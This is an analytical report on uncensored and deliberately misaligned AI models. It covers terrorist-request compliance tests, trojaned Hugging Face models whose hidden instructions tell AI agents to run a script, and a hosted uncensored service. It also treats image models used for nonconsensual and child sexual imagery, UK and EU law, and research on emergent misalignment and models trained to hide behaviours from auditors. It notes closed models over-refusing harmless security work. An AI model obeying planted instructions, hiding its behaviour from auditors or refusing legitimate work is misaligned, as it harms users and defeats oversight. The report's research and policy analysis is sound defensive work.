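These findings are good evidence that people want uncensored models and that some of those people are criminals, but they don't measure crime. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling among the four "cybercriminal activities" they study, although much of this is legal for adults. Thirty-two listings is also a small number for three forums, and an application advertised for writing malware may produce malware that doesn't work.

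Other reports of misuse are anecdotal. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an uncensored model how much explosive would destroy a building in the United States. Someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted to use AI for scam calls was told to try a tool that removes refusals. It is unclear whether either went further. Better evidence will be hard to get because usually no provider records what people ask these models.

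In July 2026 an organisation that counters terrorists' use of technology published a more systematic test. Its staff sent 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, requests for help with 26 kinds of terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third of the answers gave help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack beyond what an ordinary search would find. Two of the models, uncensored versions downloadable from public hubs, complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

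The gap between these two and ordinary models depends on how the user asks. The 27 models together complied with 17 percent of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when they claimed to be researchers, so an attacker willing to lie can get a lot of help from ordinary models. The testers also sent each request only once and did not contest refusals. A persistent user could probably get more from an ordinary model, whereas the uncensored ones had little room to comply more often. The test therefore probably overstates how much difference uncensoring makes to a patient attacker, though an impulsive one might well give up after a refusal.

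Two uncensored models are also a small sample, and compliance doesn't guarantee accuracy. The same organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, and it links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the total doesn't separate uncensored models from ordinary ones.

### Malware in five repositories

Some uncensored models endanger the people who download them. In late November 2026 the security group Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious content. All five advertised uncensored or abliterated models, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

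Two of the repositories contained a trojan, a malicious program hidden inside something that looks harmless. It ran on Windows, stole saved passwords and targeted cryptocurrency wallets. The models worked normally, but they had hidden instructions to begin each answer with a command that would start the trojan. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out that users who only chatted with the model were safe, because they had to run the command themselves. The other three repositories had hidden instructions for AI agents, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf, to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script to find out what it did.

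People had downloaded files from the five repositories 2,428 times by 27 November, and 2,807 times before Hugging Face finished removing them on 29 November, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. KIberblick criticises Malspark for calling the downloads victims in its headline. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, but the number is probably much lower than the number of downloads, because the attackers added the instructions that triggered the trojan only on 26 November, days after uploading the files. One of the malicious files was still available on another site, Ollama, on 29 November.

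Uncensored models are convenient for this kind of attack because they often come from strangers and the original developer offers no equivalent. But ordinary models can carry malware too. In May 2026, attackers copied the page of an OpenAI privacy tool and added a program that stole users' data. The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), though the attackers may have inflated the download count. Researchers then found six related repositories, only one of which had "uncensored" in its name.

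Hugging Face disabled all five November repositories within about three days of Malspark's scan. These were easy cases under the content policy, because a file that contains a trojan transmits malicious code whatever its stated purpose. The policy gives moderators much less guidance on a model whose files contain no malware but which will write a trojan on request.

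## A paid service that runs uncensored models

Anyone can download an uncensored model from Hugging Face, but running a capable one takes expensive hardware. Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, runs such models on its own servers and charges for access. It removed many of the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and launched the altered version on 31 August 2026. Customers can't download the altered weights, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The company can therefore control how people use its version.

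### What the service offers and what it blocks

Customers can query the model in a browser or through an API. The API accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so programmers who already use either company's models can switch with very little work. On its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company seeks customers such as red teams, content moderators, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors. It also offers to generate training data that other models refuse to write. Moderators can use such data because software that detects harassment has to learn from examples of it. *LLMs for Security Teams*, the company's page for security firms, lists a price of about $5 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

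A spokesperson said the models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). The models can't generate images or video. The spokesperson did not list cyberattacks or biological weapons among the exceptions. When TechCrunch tested the service for a report in early September, it agreed to write code for stealing a browser's saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026). Two answers don't show how often the service complies, but the company advertises only 3 refusals in a test of 100 harmful requests. That figure may come from an earlier model.

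The answer about the pathogen is much harder to defend than the one about passwords. Security testers write password-stealing tools because clients pay them to imitate criminals. But few of the customers that Abliteration seeks would need help growing a pathogen, and the possible harm is far greater.

On 23 October the company added a cheaper model, which it described as a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for "defenders who need access to the most cyber-capable models". Wright calls this the worst possible time. That week, researchers had disclosed two major vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and developers were racing to repair their sites. Attackers gain most from a capable model while many sites remain unrepaired, but defenders also need the most help then, for example to test whether a repair works. The timing is therefore a better argument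 for checking who the customers are than for withholding the model from everyone.

### Which controls the company uses

Like any seller of hosted access, Abliteration could identify its customers, filter requests and answers, keep records, and close accounts, but it does little to identify anyone. In May 2026, before the GLM-5.3 version came out, its *Documentation* mentioned a free tier for anonymous users. The company still had no robust identity verification when that version launched, according to SC Media's summary of TechCrunch's report. Payment records give some information about who paying customers are, but don't show whether they are security testers or thieves.

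The company must have some way of blocking the two subjects it says it excludes, perhaps by filtering requests or leaving some of the model's refusals in place. It has therefore accepted that a seller of "unrestricted" AI can refuse some work, so it can't object in principle to refusing help with biological weapons as well.

Most other filtering is up to the customer. Abliteration sells a separate product for this, described in *Policy Gateway*. The gateway sits between the customer's software and the model and checks each request and response against rules the customer has written. It can then allow, refuse, rewrite or escalate the text, or remove sensitive details from it. The company's sample rules for a security firm allow requests for code that exploits vulnerabilities, but escalate requests that go beyond what the firm's client has authorised. They also limit each user to two million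 tokens a day, or about $10 worth at the listed price.

These controls would help a security firm supervise its employees, but they offer the public little protection from a malicious customer, who can set every rule to "allow" or not buy the gateway. The company's slogan, "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned", is therefore accurate only for customers who choose to restrict their own use.

By default, Abliteration doesn't store prompts or answers. According to its *Zero Retention* policy, it processes them in memory and keeps only each request's token count, time, any error code, and billing details. The same default applies to customers who buy the gateway. *Policy Gateway Security & Privacy* explains that they can turn on an audit log, which records each decision, the reason for it, and the kind of content that triggered it, but not the text. The log can also include an identifier for the person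 who made the request, if the customer supplies one.

The company's terms allow only authorised security testing, for which customers need written permission from the owner of any system they target. The company says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts, but it has few records to search. Suppose a hospital finds malware on its network and suspects that someone wrote it with Abliteration's model. A provider that kept prompts for a month could search them for the code. Unless someone already knew which account to look at, Abliteration could only list the accounts active at the time.

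The company could still notice unusual patterns of use. Its *Trust Center* lists rate limits and anomaly detection among its security practices. These could expose a stolen account that suddenly sends far more requests than usual. They are much less useful against an attacker who makes a few well-chosen requests, and a legitimate security test can also cause a surge.

### Whether hosts should have to screen requests and customers

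Gizmodo reported in September that no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found it alarming that US companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". *Guardrails Under Test*, the July 2026 study that sent terrorists' requests to 27 models, calls for obligations that also cover inference providers, the companies that run models for others.

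Rules could require the service to run classifiers, programs that estimate whether a request or answer belongs to a dangerous category, such as attack code or help with a pathogen. They could also require it to check customers' identity and purpose before giving them access. Each measure can partly make up for a weakness in the other.

A hypothetical host receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them from attackers. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the attackers' requests and 2 percent of everyone else's. It catches 900 dangerous requests but also flags 19,980 legitimate ones, so only about 4 percent of the flags are correct. If the host blocked every flagged request, it would annoy customers who chose it to avoid needless refusals. If staff instead spent two minutes reviewing each flag, they would need almost 700 hours a day.

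If verified security firms send nine-tenths of the honest requests that the classifier flags, and the host exempts those firms from blocking, false alarms fall to 1,998 and about 31 percent of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that no attacker passes the identity check or steals a verified firm's account. Even so, a host that knows its customers can interpret requests much better, because a tester and a criminal may ask for the same code.

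Requests about biological weapons need less of this interpretation. A company that hosts general-purpose models can block them by default and make individual exceptions, such as for a team building a biological classifier. Abliteration would lose few of the customers it advertises to, and the block would address the most serious of TechCrunch's findings.

### Objections about privacy, cost and displacement

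Privacy matters a great deal to security testers because their prompts can contain details of a client's network and of unfixed flaws. A log of those prompts would be valuable to a thief, so a host has good reason to limit what it stores. But a classifier can examine a request in memory and then discard it, and an identity check doesn't require storing prompts.

For some customers, OpenAI already screens requests without storing them. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, and concedes that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. An attacker could, for example, ask for a piece of malware in ten harmless-looking parts. OpenAI has previewed a system meant to detect such patterns without retaining prompts. If it works, it would considerably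 weaken the privacy objection, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as solvable.

Identity checks also reduce customers' privacy. A researcher who studies a violent group may not want any company to hold a record linking their name to an uncensored model. A host could reduce this problem by paying another firm to verify customers and storing only the result, or by letting people use its weaker models anonymously.

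The cost of screening depends mainly on how much of it people have to do. A classifier that added 10% to the cost of each request would raise Abliteration's price from $5 to $5.50 per million tokens, which few businesses would notice. An identity check is a fixed cost, so it affects small customers most. Someone who uses 200,000 tokens a month pays about a dollar, so a two-dollar check would cost more than a month of service. The host could avoid this by checking only customers who want the most capable models. Judging by the 700 hours in the example, human review is much more expensive, and it requires staff to read the prompts.

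The last objection is that attackers would move to their own hardware, where nobody could screen them. Some would, since uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 are available on Hugging Face, and others would turn to less careful hosts. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, feared that Abliteration's launch would "spark a secondary ‘grey market’" of companies selling models without safeguards, according to Gizmodo. A rule in one country would not apply to hosts in another.

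Still, Abliteration's business is evidence that moving takes some effort. Its customers pay for a model whose original weights are free, presumably because they don't want to alter it themselves or buy the machines to run it. This objection is therefore strongest for small models that run on a laptop. The most capable models need servers, and an attacker who rents them has to deal with another company that could ask questions.

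### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM 5.2

SC Media reports that Devon, a co-founder of Abliteration, argues defenders need to imitate bad actors to "move as fast as possible". The company also complains that a closed model's refusals can interrupt automated security work, and that a provider can change its filters without warning. Both complaints are reasonable. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers said it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

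The best evidence for the defenders' case is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion into its servers. When closed models mistakenly blocked some of the work, the company turned to GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai. An investigator may have to ask a model what an intruder's commands do, and a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

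This is strong evidence that refusals can obstruct urgent defensive work. Hugging Face was the victim of a real attack and could not wait for a provider to adjust its filters. This is also a good reason for security teams to keep a backup model that no outside company can switch off.

But Hugging Face used the unaltered version of GLM 5.2, so the case doesn't show that defenders need a model without refusals. It also doesn't show that anyone should be able to buy access to such a model without an identity check, since Hugging Face is a well-known company that could easily have passed one.

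The case is also weak evidence of what red teams need. Hugging Face was trying to understand an attack that had already happened, whereas a red team has to carry out its own attacks. An ordinary open-weight model might help with the first task and refuse the second. Some testers may therefore need an altered model, but one incident response isn't enough to show how many.

### Vetted access to closed models

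The developer of a closed model can meet part of this need by relaxing its safeguards for security professionals whose identity and purpose it has checked. They could then use a capable model for tasks that the developer blocks for the public. The developer could still screen for requests that their work never requires, and end access for anyone who misused it.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, according to its *Your data*. Customers who want OpenAI to keep none of this content need its prior approval and must accept additional requirements. Abliteration gives every customer that privacy by default. OpenAI's policy is better suited to a model that can help with attacks, because customers with a good reason for secrecy can still get it, but only after the company has learned who they are.

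Anthropic introduced a stricter rule in June 2026, requiring businesses that used Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later announced that companies with zero-retention policies would be able to store the records themselves, on their own servers or with certain cloud providers, and it waived retention for eligible customers until this was ready. Storing records this way could still give investigators evidence after an attack, without the developer holding every client's secrets. However, a malicious customer would have a reason to delete the records, so this arrangement works best for customers who have already passed a check.

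Vetted access has drawbacks for defenders. Companies need approval before an intruder breaks in, because applying afterwards may take too long. Freelancers and small firms may find it harder than large companies to prove their purpose. The developer can also change the terms or withdraw access, and some clients will not let a tester send their data to an outside company. For such work, an open-weight model on the tester's own machines is still the better choice.

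A service can vet its customers without using a closed model. Abliteration keeps its altered weights on its own servers, so it could check customers before giving them access to its most capable models, block help with biological weapons by default, and keep short-term logs for all customers except those it has approved. Honest red teams would have to complete some paperwork, but they would still get a model that does work that other models refuse.

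## Image models used to make sexual images of real people and children

Many models on public hubs can generate images, unlike Abliteration.ai's service, and people use them to make sexual images of others without their consent. This requires no expertise or unusually capable model. In 2025 one hub banned a large class of these models, but many of them soon reappeared on another.

### From Civitai to Hugging Face

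In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models that recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media reported that it acted under pressure from payment processors, which didn't want to be associated with nonconsensual sexual images. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had collected data from the site, found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models.

Many of these files were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-ons that adjust an existing image generator, for example so that it can depict a particular person. A LoRA works only when combined with a generator, which may come from another developer and another website. A hub can therefore host a LoRA made to depict a victim without hosting the generator needed to produce the images.

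Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and its users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. By July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of the number Civitai had deleted. They gave the copies generic names such as "Test model", so visitors could not tell from a page whom the model depicted. A separate website matched the copies to their original names and sample images.

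404 Media found the copies with the help of Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, which included each file's checksum. Hugging Face could have used the same list to find exact copies, whatever their names. An uploader can defeat this check by altering the file, but the archivists also identified models by checksum, so they had a reason to leave the files unchanged.

The payment processors got results quickly and without a new law. But they were protecting their own reputations, and the same motive could lead them to object to lawful sexual material. They also have less influence over a hub like Hugging Face, which gives models away and earns money from computing and other services, than over a site that relies on sexual content for much of its traffic.

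### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face's content policy banned sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, but it didn't ban models of real people. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media accepted that people might use those for satire, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities. A model of an actress can be used to make sexual content but isn't sexual content itself, so Hugging Face could have argued that many of the 5,000 models broke no rule. It didn't argue this publicly or answer 404 Media's questions.

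About a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models that were much harder to defend. Dozens had explicit file names and were meant for making pornographic images of female celebrities. One, on the site for almost five months, was for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer judged that all of this violated the policy, which seems right because the uploaders had stated the purpose themselves.

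Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that people should report such content to the company. Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, and by 24 July it had removed some but not all of the models. The description of one remaining video model referred to the same actress's appearance in a film released when she was 15. The most prolific uploaders kept their accounts, and a brief search found many more pornographic models from them.

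Relying on reports works particularly badly here, because a woman can't report a model of herself if it is named "Test model" and she doesn't know it exists. As with uncensored language models, a few accounts seem to have supplied much of the material, so reviewing those accounts would have achieved more than checking the links journalists sent.

### Editors that can undress anyone in a photograph

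A ban on models of real people does not cover general image editors, which change an uploaded photograph by following a written instruction. Someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate needs only one photo of her, not a model trained on her face. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated how Spaces, the web applications on Hugging Face, make such editors available.

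On 25 June 2026, researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent of these showed evidence of output moderation, and none screened the user's instructions or uploaded pictures. The 3 percent figure is apparently the one the Joint Economic Committee cited in its letter. The few Spaces that checked their output typically used a ready-made filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, so the developers of the other Spaces could have added one with little work.

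Bouchaud and Semenzin then tested nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it to undress the person. Seven complied with a single plain request.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. The Spaces received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. An AI model classed 73 percent of them as sexual. The rest were ordinary tasks such as removing a background.

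About 655 of the sexual requests (83 percent) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95 percent of those people were women. Around 53 of the sexual requests (6.7 percent) targeted a minor. Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6 percent of all submissions, so a rule like Civitai's would have little effect if it protected only celebrities, even if a hub extended it to image-editing models. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people were real rather than AI-generated.

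### How much the study proves

The 3 percent figure covers only safeguards that a Space's author wrote into its code. A Space could still be protected if its model refuses sexual requests or if it sends requests to a company that filters them. The test of nine models suggests this is less likely for image editors, but nine is a small sample, and the test does not show whether the many Spaces for other tasks are protected in these ways.

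The 73 percent figure is a share of submissions to a few unfamiliar Spaces, not of Hugging Face's users or of everything they do there. People with ordinary editing tasks have plenty of established tools, so an unknown Space may attract an unusual share of people whose requests other tools refuse. Bouchaud and Semenzin are therefore too confident in calling the figure a lower bound on the grounds that they didn't market their Spaces for sexual use.

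The error message may also have inflated the count. Someone who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and each new wording counts as a distinct submission. If 100 people each tried six wordings, they would account for 600 of the 1,081 submissions. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not record accounts or internet addresses, so nobody can tell how many people were involved.

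The figure for minors is especially uncertain because age is hard to judge from a picture. The researchers checked a subset of the classifications by hand but gave no error rate. Even half as many requests involving children, in one week on a few obscure demos, would still be a serious finding.

The experiment was more careful than Kilcher's with GPT-4chan, since it exposed nobody to harmful output, and the researchers gave Hugging Face their findings before publication. However, they kept what users submitted, apparently including the pictures, so they may hold photographs of people who don't know that someone tried to make nude images of them.

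Hugging Face runs Spaces on its own servers, so it could require an output filter on every Space that generates images, but a filter can't detect whether the person depicted has consented. Blocking all nudity would also block lawful erotic art, which Bouchaud and Semenzin do not oppose. For image editors, a narrower filter could compare the uploaded picture with the result and block only results that show more nudity. This would stop many of the abusive requests in the study, but it would also block people who want to make such edits to photos of themselves.

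### Why notice and removal works badly for models

Under ordinary notice-and-removal rules, a website is not liable for illegal material that a user uploads until the website learns of it, and must then remove it. This works reasonably well for a photograph or an article because a moderator can look at it and decide whether it is illegal. Bouchaud and Semenzin found articles on Hugging Face that ranked undressing services by cost and quality, and a moderator could judge these articles in minutes.

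*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) argues that models are harder to judge because they both store content and work as open-ended tools. A generative model memorises some of its training data, and GPT-J, the base of GPT-4chan, memorised at least 1 percent. The paper compares a model whose contents are easy to retrieve to a compressed file. If a simple request retrieves an illegal picture, the model's host is in much the same position as a host of the picture, and could be liable if it ignores a notice.

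A model can produce things that were never in its training data in that form, such as a new sentence in a real person's voice. Gorwa and Veale call this semantic reconstruction. A sexual image of a celebrity who never posed for one is a similar case. There is no original picture to identify in a takedown notice, and the hub hosting the model often can't see the training data, so it may learn of the problem only after many people have used the model.

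Treating a model as a tool raises different problems, because the same file can be used for satire, research or abuse and can produce any number of images. Suppose a victim sends the hub proof that someone used a popular general-purpose image-editing model to make a sexual image of her. If this counts as notice that the model is illegal, one person's abuse could force the removal of a model that thousands of people use lawfully. If it doesn't, the hub can delete the image but has no duty to act on the model.

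A moderator could test a model by running it, but a test for child sexual abuse material might create illegal images. Moderators would often do better to examine the evidence around the file. For the re-uploaded Civitai models, the names, sample images and archive entries revealed their purpose. Such evidence is much less helpful for a general-purpose image-editing model, so the hub would have to judge whether the model's safeguards are adequate.

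Gorwa and Veale wrote that model hubs existed in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" and had to make their own rules. They compared 11 hubs in November 2023 and found that only Hugging Face and GitHub had policies that explicitly covered more than outputs and uses. Civitai, whose policy did not, later adopted the stricter rule on models of real people. Pressure on a company seems to have mattered more than the breadth of its written policy.

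### Laws that apply to the tool

Governments have since made some of these tools themselves illegal. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates separate offences for tools that make child sexual abuse images and tools that make fake intimate images. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate either kind of material.

| | UK: child abuse image tools | UK: fake intimate image tools | EU ban |
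|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Not by 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison, a fine, or both | Three years in prison, a fine, or both | €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Maker | Covered | Covered | Covered when placing a system on the market or putting it into service |
| Uploader | Covered as a supplier | Covered as a supplier | Unclear for hobbyists |
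| Hub | Exempt for stored files if it did not know and removes them promptly on learning | Same exemption | Unclear |
| User | Covered for possessing the tool | Not covered for possession alone | Covered for using a system to make the material, with doubt about private use |

### The two UK offences

The offence on child abuse images covers anyone who makes or adapts a "thing" for creating such images or for "facilitating" their creation. It also covers anyone who possesses, supplies or offers to supply such a thing, which can be a program, electronic information or a service. Because the offence includes "facilitating", a person who uploads a LoRA can't avoid liability by arguing that the file needs a separate generator.

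A person who didn't know what the file was, and had no reason to suspect it, has a defence. So does someone who received it without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too. Parallel provisions cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* shows that the government had brought none of the three into force by 25 August 2026.

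The developer of an ordinary image generator probably doesn't commit this offence just because some users misuse it, since the developer didn't make it for that purpose. The offence also imposes no general duty to add safeguards. It therefore suits specialised models well, but would do little about a careless developer whose general-purpose image editor undresses children on request.

The offence on fake intimate images is broader in some respects. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a court must ask whether a reasonable person would think, in all the circumstances, that the defendant made or supplied the thing for creating such images. A generic name would therefore not protect an uploader who advertised the same file elsewhere with explicit samples. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the depicted person's consent, which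 would be very difficult for the author of an undressing app with no filter.

Both offences exempt hubs that store users' files without knowing what the files are and remove them promptly once they find out. This is close to ordinary notice and removal, so the problem that Gorwa and Veale describe remains. A hub could still claim not to know what "Test model" does, though that excuse would be much weaker after a journalist sent it the link with an explanation, as Transformer did. The exemption also covers only storing information, and a hub that runs a Space on its own servers arguably does more than that.

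The Act also makes it an offence to run, maintain or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. A hub that is only slow to act would not have that intention. This offence was not in force by 25 August either.

### The EU ban

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added their own version of the ban on sexualised AI deepfakes to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act. The European Commission had not proposed one. The Council and Parliament reached a deal in May 2026 after global outrage over images from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*.

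For adults, the ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. A provider is the person or company that places a system on the market or puts it into service. Providers break the ban if they offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

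The second rule covers general-purpose systems, which the UK offences mostly do not. A general image editor can stay on the market, but its provider must take reasonable measures to prevent people from using it to undress others in images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests refusal training, cleaning the training data and filtering prompts and outputs. It also expects providers to correct misuse that they observe or learn about, where reasonable given how they released the system, and mentions open-source releases as a case to consider.

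Open-weight developers need that allowance because they can't correct downloaded copies, but the wording doesn't settle whether they are responsible when users defeat safeguards with LoRAs. For example, a user could add one of these small files from a hub to an image model that was trained to refuse sexual requests. If the addition counts as a significant modification, the original developer is probably not responsible. If it doesn't, the developer would need safeguards that survive common add-ons, which may be very hard to build. The Commission was still consulting on guidelines until January 2027.

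It is also unclear how far the ban applies to people who re-upload models. The AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free. A volunteer who copies an existing model to another hub may be neither the first supplier nor acting commercially, and a LoRA may not be an AI system by itself. The ban is therefore more useful against companies that run undressing apps than against the archivists who moved Civitai's models.

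Users break the ban if they use a system to make the material, even if the system is lawful, but not if it produces the material by accident. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities, so the ban may not cover a teenager who makes such images at home. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then publishing them, so it also may not cover someone who never publishes the images.

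The Commission has so far relied on a separate law, the Digital Services Act, for hubs and other distributors. On the day the ban began to apply, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not Hugging Face, how they were limiting the spread of undressing apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities responsible for enforcing the AI Act. One day is too short to judge the ban, but fines can have little effect in countries that have no authority to impose them.

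Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights group Witness wants oversight to extend to app stores, platforms and payment services. Civitai's ban suggests that payment services could be particularly effective against sites that charge for images, including those outside the EU. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue, for *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), that the EU ban should at least make large companies think more about protective measures. This is plausible, since large companies have the most to lose from a fine based on turnover.

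### Safety testers

A developer can't be sure that a model won't produce child abuse images without trying to make it produce some, and even synthetic images can be illegal. The EU ban makes an exception where national law provides a defence, and the official text gives examples such as police work and red-teaming to check compliance with the ban. A test that is lawful in one member state might therefore be illegal in another.

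Testing is easier for images of adults. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested whether the models would undress an AI-generated person, which avoided making an intimate image of anyone real. The same approach doesn't work for children because the EU ban on child abuse material also covers wholly synthetic images.

The UK offences have defences for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, for the intelligence services, and for the online safety regulator Ofcom and people assisting it. AI developers and academics have no general exemption, so they would have to prove that their tests served to prevent or investigate crime. The UK government has also announced laws that would let trusted organisations check whether AI models have adequate protections, according to Today's Family Lawyer. Authorisation in advance would be much safer for testers than a defence they must prove in court. Once the offence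 on child abuse images is in force, an independent researcher who lacks authorisation and suspects a model on a hub would be wiser to report the page than to download the file.

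## Research models trained to misbehave

Safety researchers also deliberately train language models to misbehave. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed to study disease. Each has a known fault, such as deceiving its users, but is usually no better than an ordinary model at tasks that would help a criminal. Researchers have published dozens of these models, and anyone can download most of them.

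### Why researchers build model organisms and share the weights

Model organisms are useful because their makers know what is wrong with them. If a detection method finds no hidden goal in a model that was trained to have one, the method has failed. The same result in a commercial chatbot could also mean that the chatbot has no hidden goal.

Other models trained to misbehave help researchers study how faults arise. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for example by stating that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Their best open-weight example was hard to study because only 6 percent of its answers were misaligned and 33 percent were incoherent.

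In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made cleaner examples by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, and another AI model graded the answers. Their versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 percent of the time and incoherent answers less than 1 percent of the time. Even a Llama model with one billion weights gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time.

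Retraining doesn't always reproduce such a fault, which is one reason other researchers need the original weights. The research group EleutherAI used insecure code to train the same base model as Betley and colleagues. The group reports on the model card that its version, *Qwen-Coder-Insecure*, did not give misaligned answers, "for reasons we don't currently understand". Anyone with the original weights can confirm that the original model misbehaves, but they would also need the training data and settings to find out why the two models differ.

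Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. Turner and colleagues found it in all nine models they trained, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the training earlier usually prevented it and preserved over 90 percent of the performance on the intended task. One reader of Turner and colleagues' post objected that going from bad medical advice to other bad advice is too small a step to count as broad misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on the same three subjects with 168 prompts on other subjects, and 27 to 35 percent of answers were misaligned. So the high rates probably don't depend on the choice of eight questions, and critics who have the weights can try their own. This doesn't settle what should count as broad misalignment.

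Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, and they can learn little from its answers alone. Turner and colleagues produced misalignment by attaching a very small LoRA, a set of added weights, to one of a model's 48 layers. With the LoRA attached, up to 21.5 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. Because the change is so small, researchers have far fewer numbers to search for the cause of the misalignment.

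*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of misbehaving models for testing detection methods. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

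The agent guessed correctly in 35.5 percent of its attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another model write many passages for the organism to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that examined or changed the organism's internal calculations helped mainly with the models easiest to audit. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A detection method tested on only one organism could therefore seem much better than it is.

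These results weaken the claim that every auditor needs the weights. The three best tools only exchanged text with the model, so a host could support them without letting anyone download the weights. Other methods do need the weights. For example, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* looks for hidden behaviours in the AuditBench models partly by analysing how fine-tuning changed their weights.

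Model organisms can also be poor substitutes for models that develop faults on their own. In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, a researcher who organised a similar project calls its organisms "too toy" for the results to apply to powerful AI. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their organisms may be easier to audit than models with less narrowly trained faults. Published organisms are therefore better for exposing weak detection methods than for proving that a method will work on a future model.

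### What researchers have released

| Release | Access | Stated purpose | Warning or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original insecure-code model (32.8 billion weights) | Open download | Accompanies the research paper | "Not suited for production workloads" |
| Turner and colleagues' models (0.5 to 32 billion) | Open download | Speed up research on emergent misalignment | Training data in an archive with a public password |
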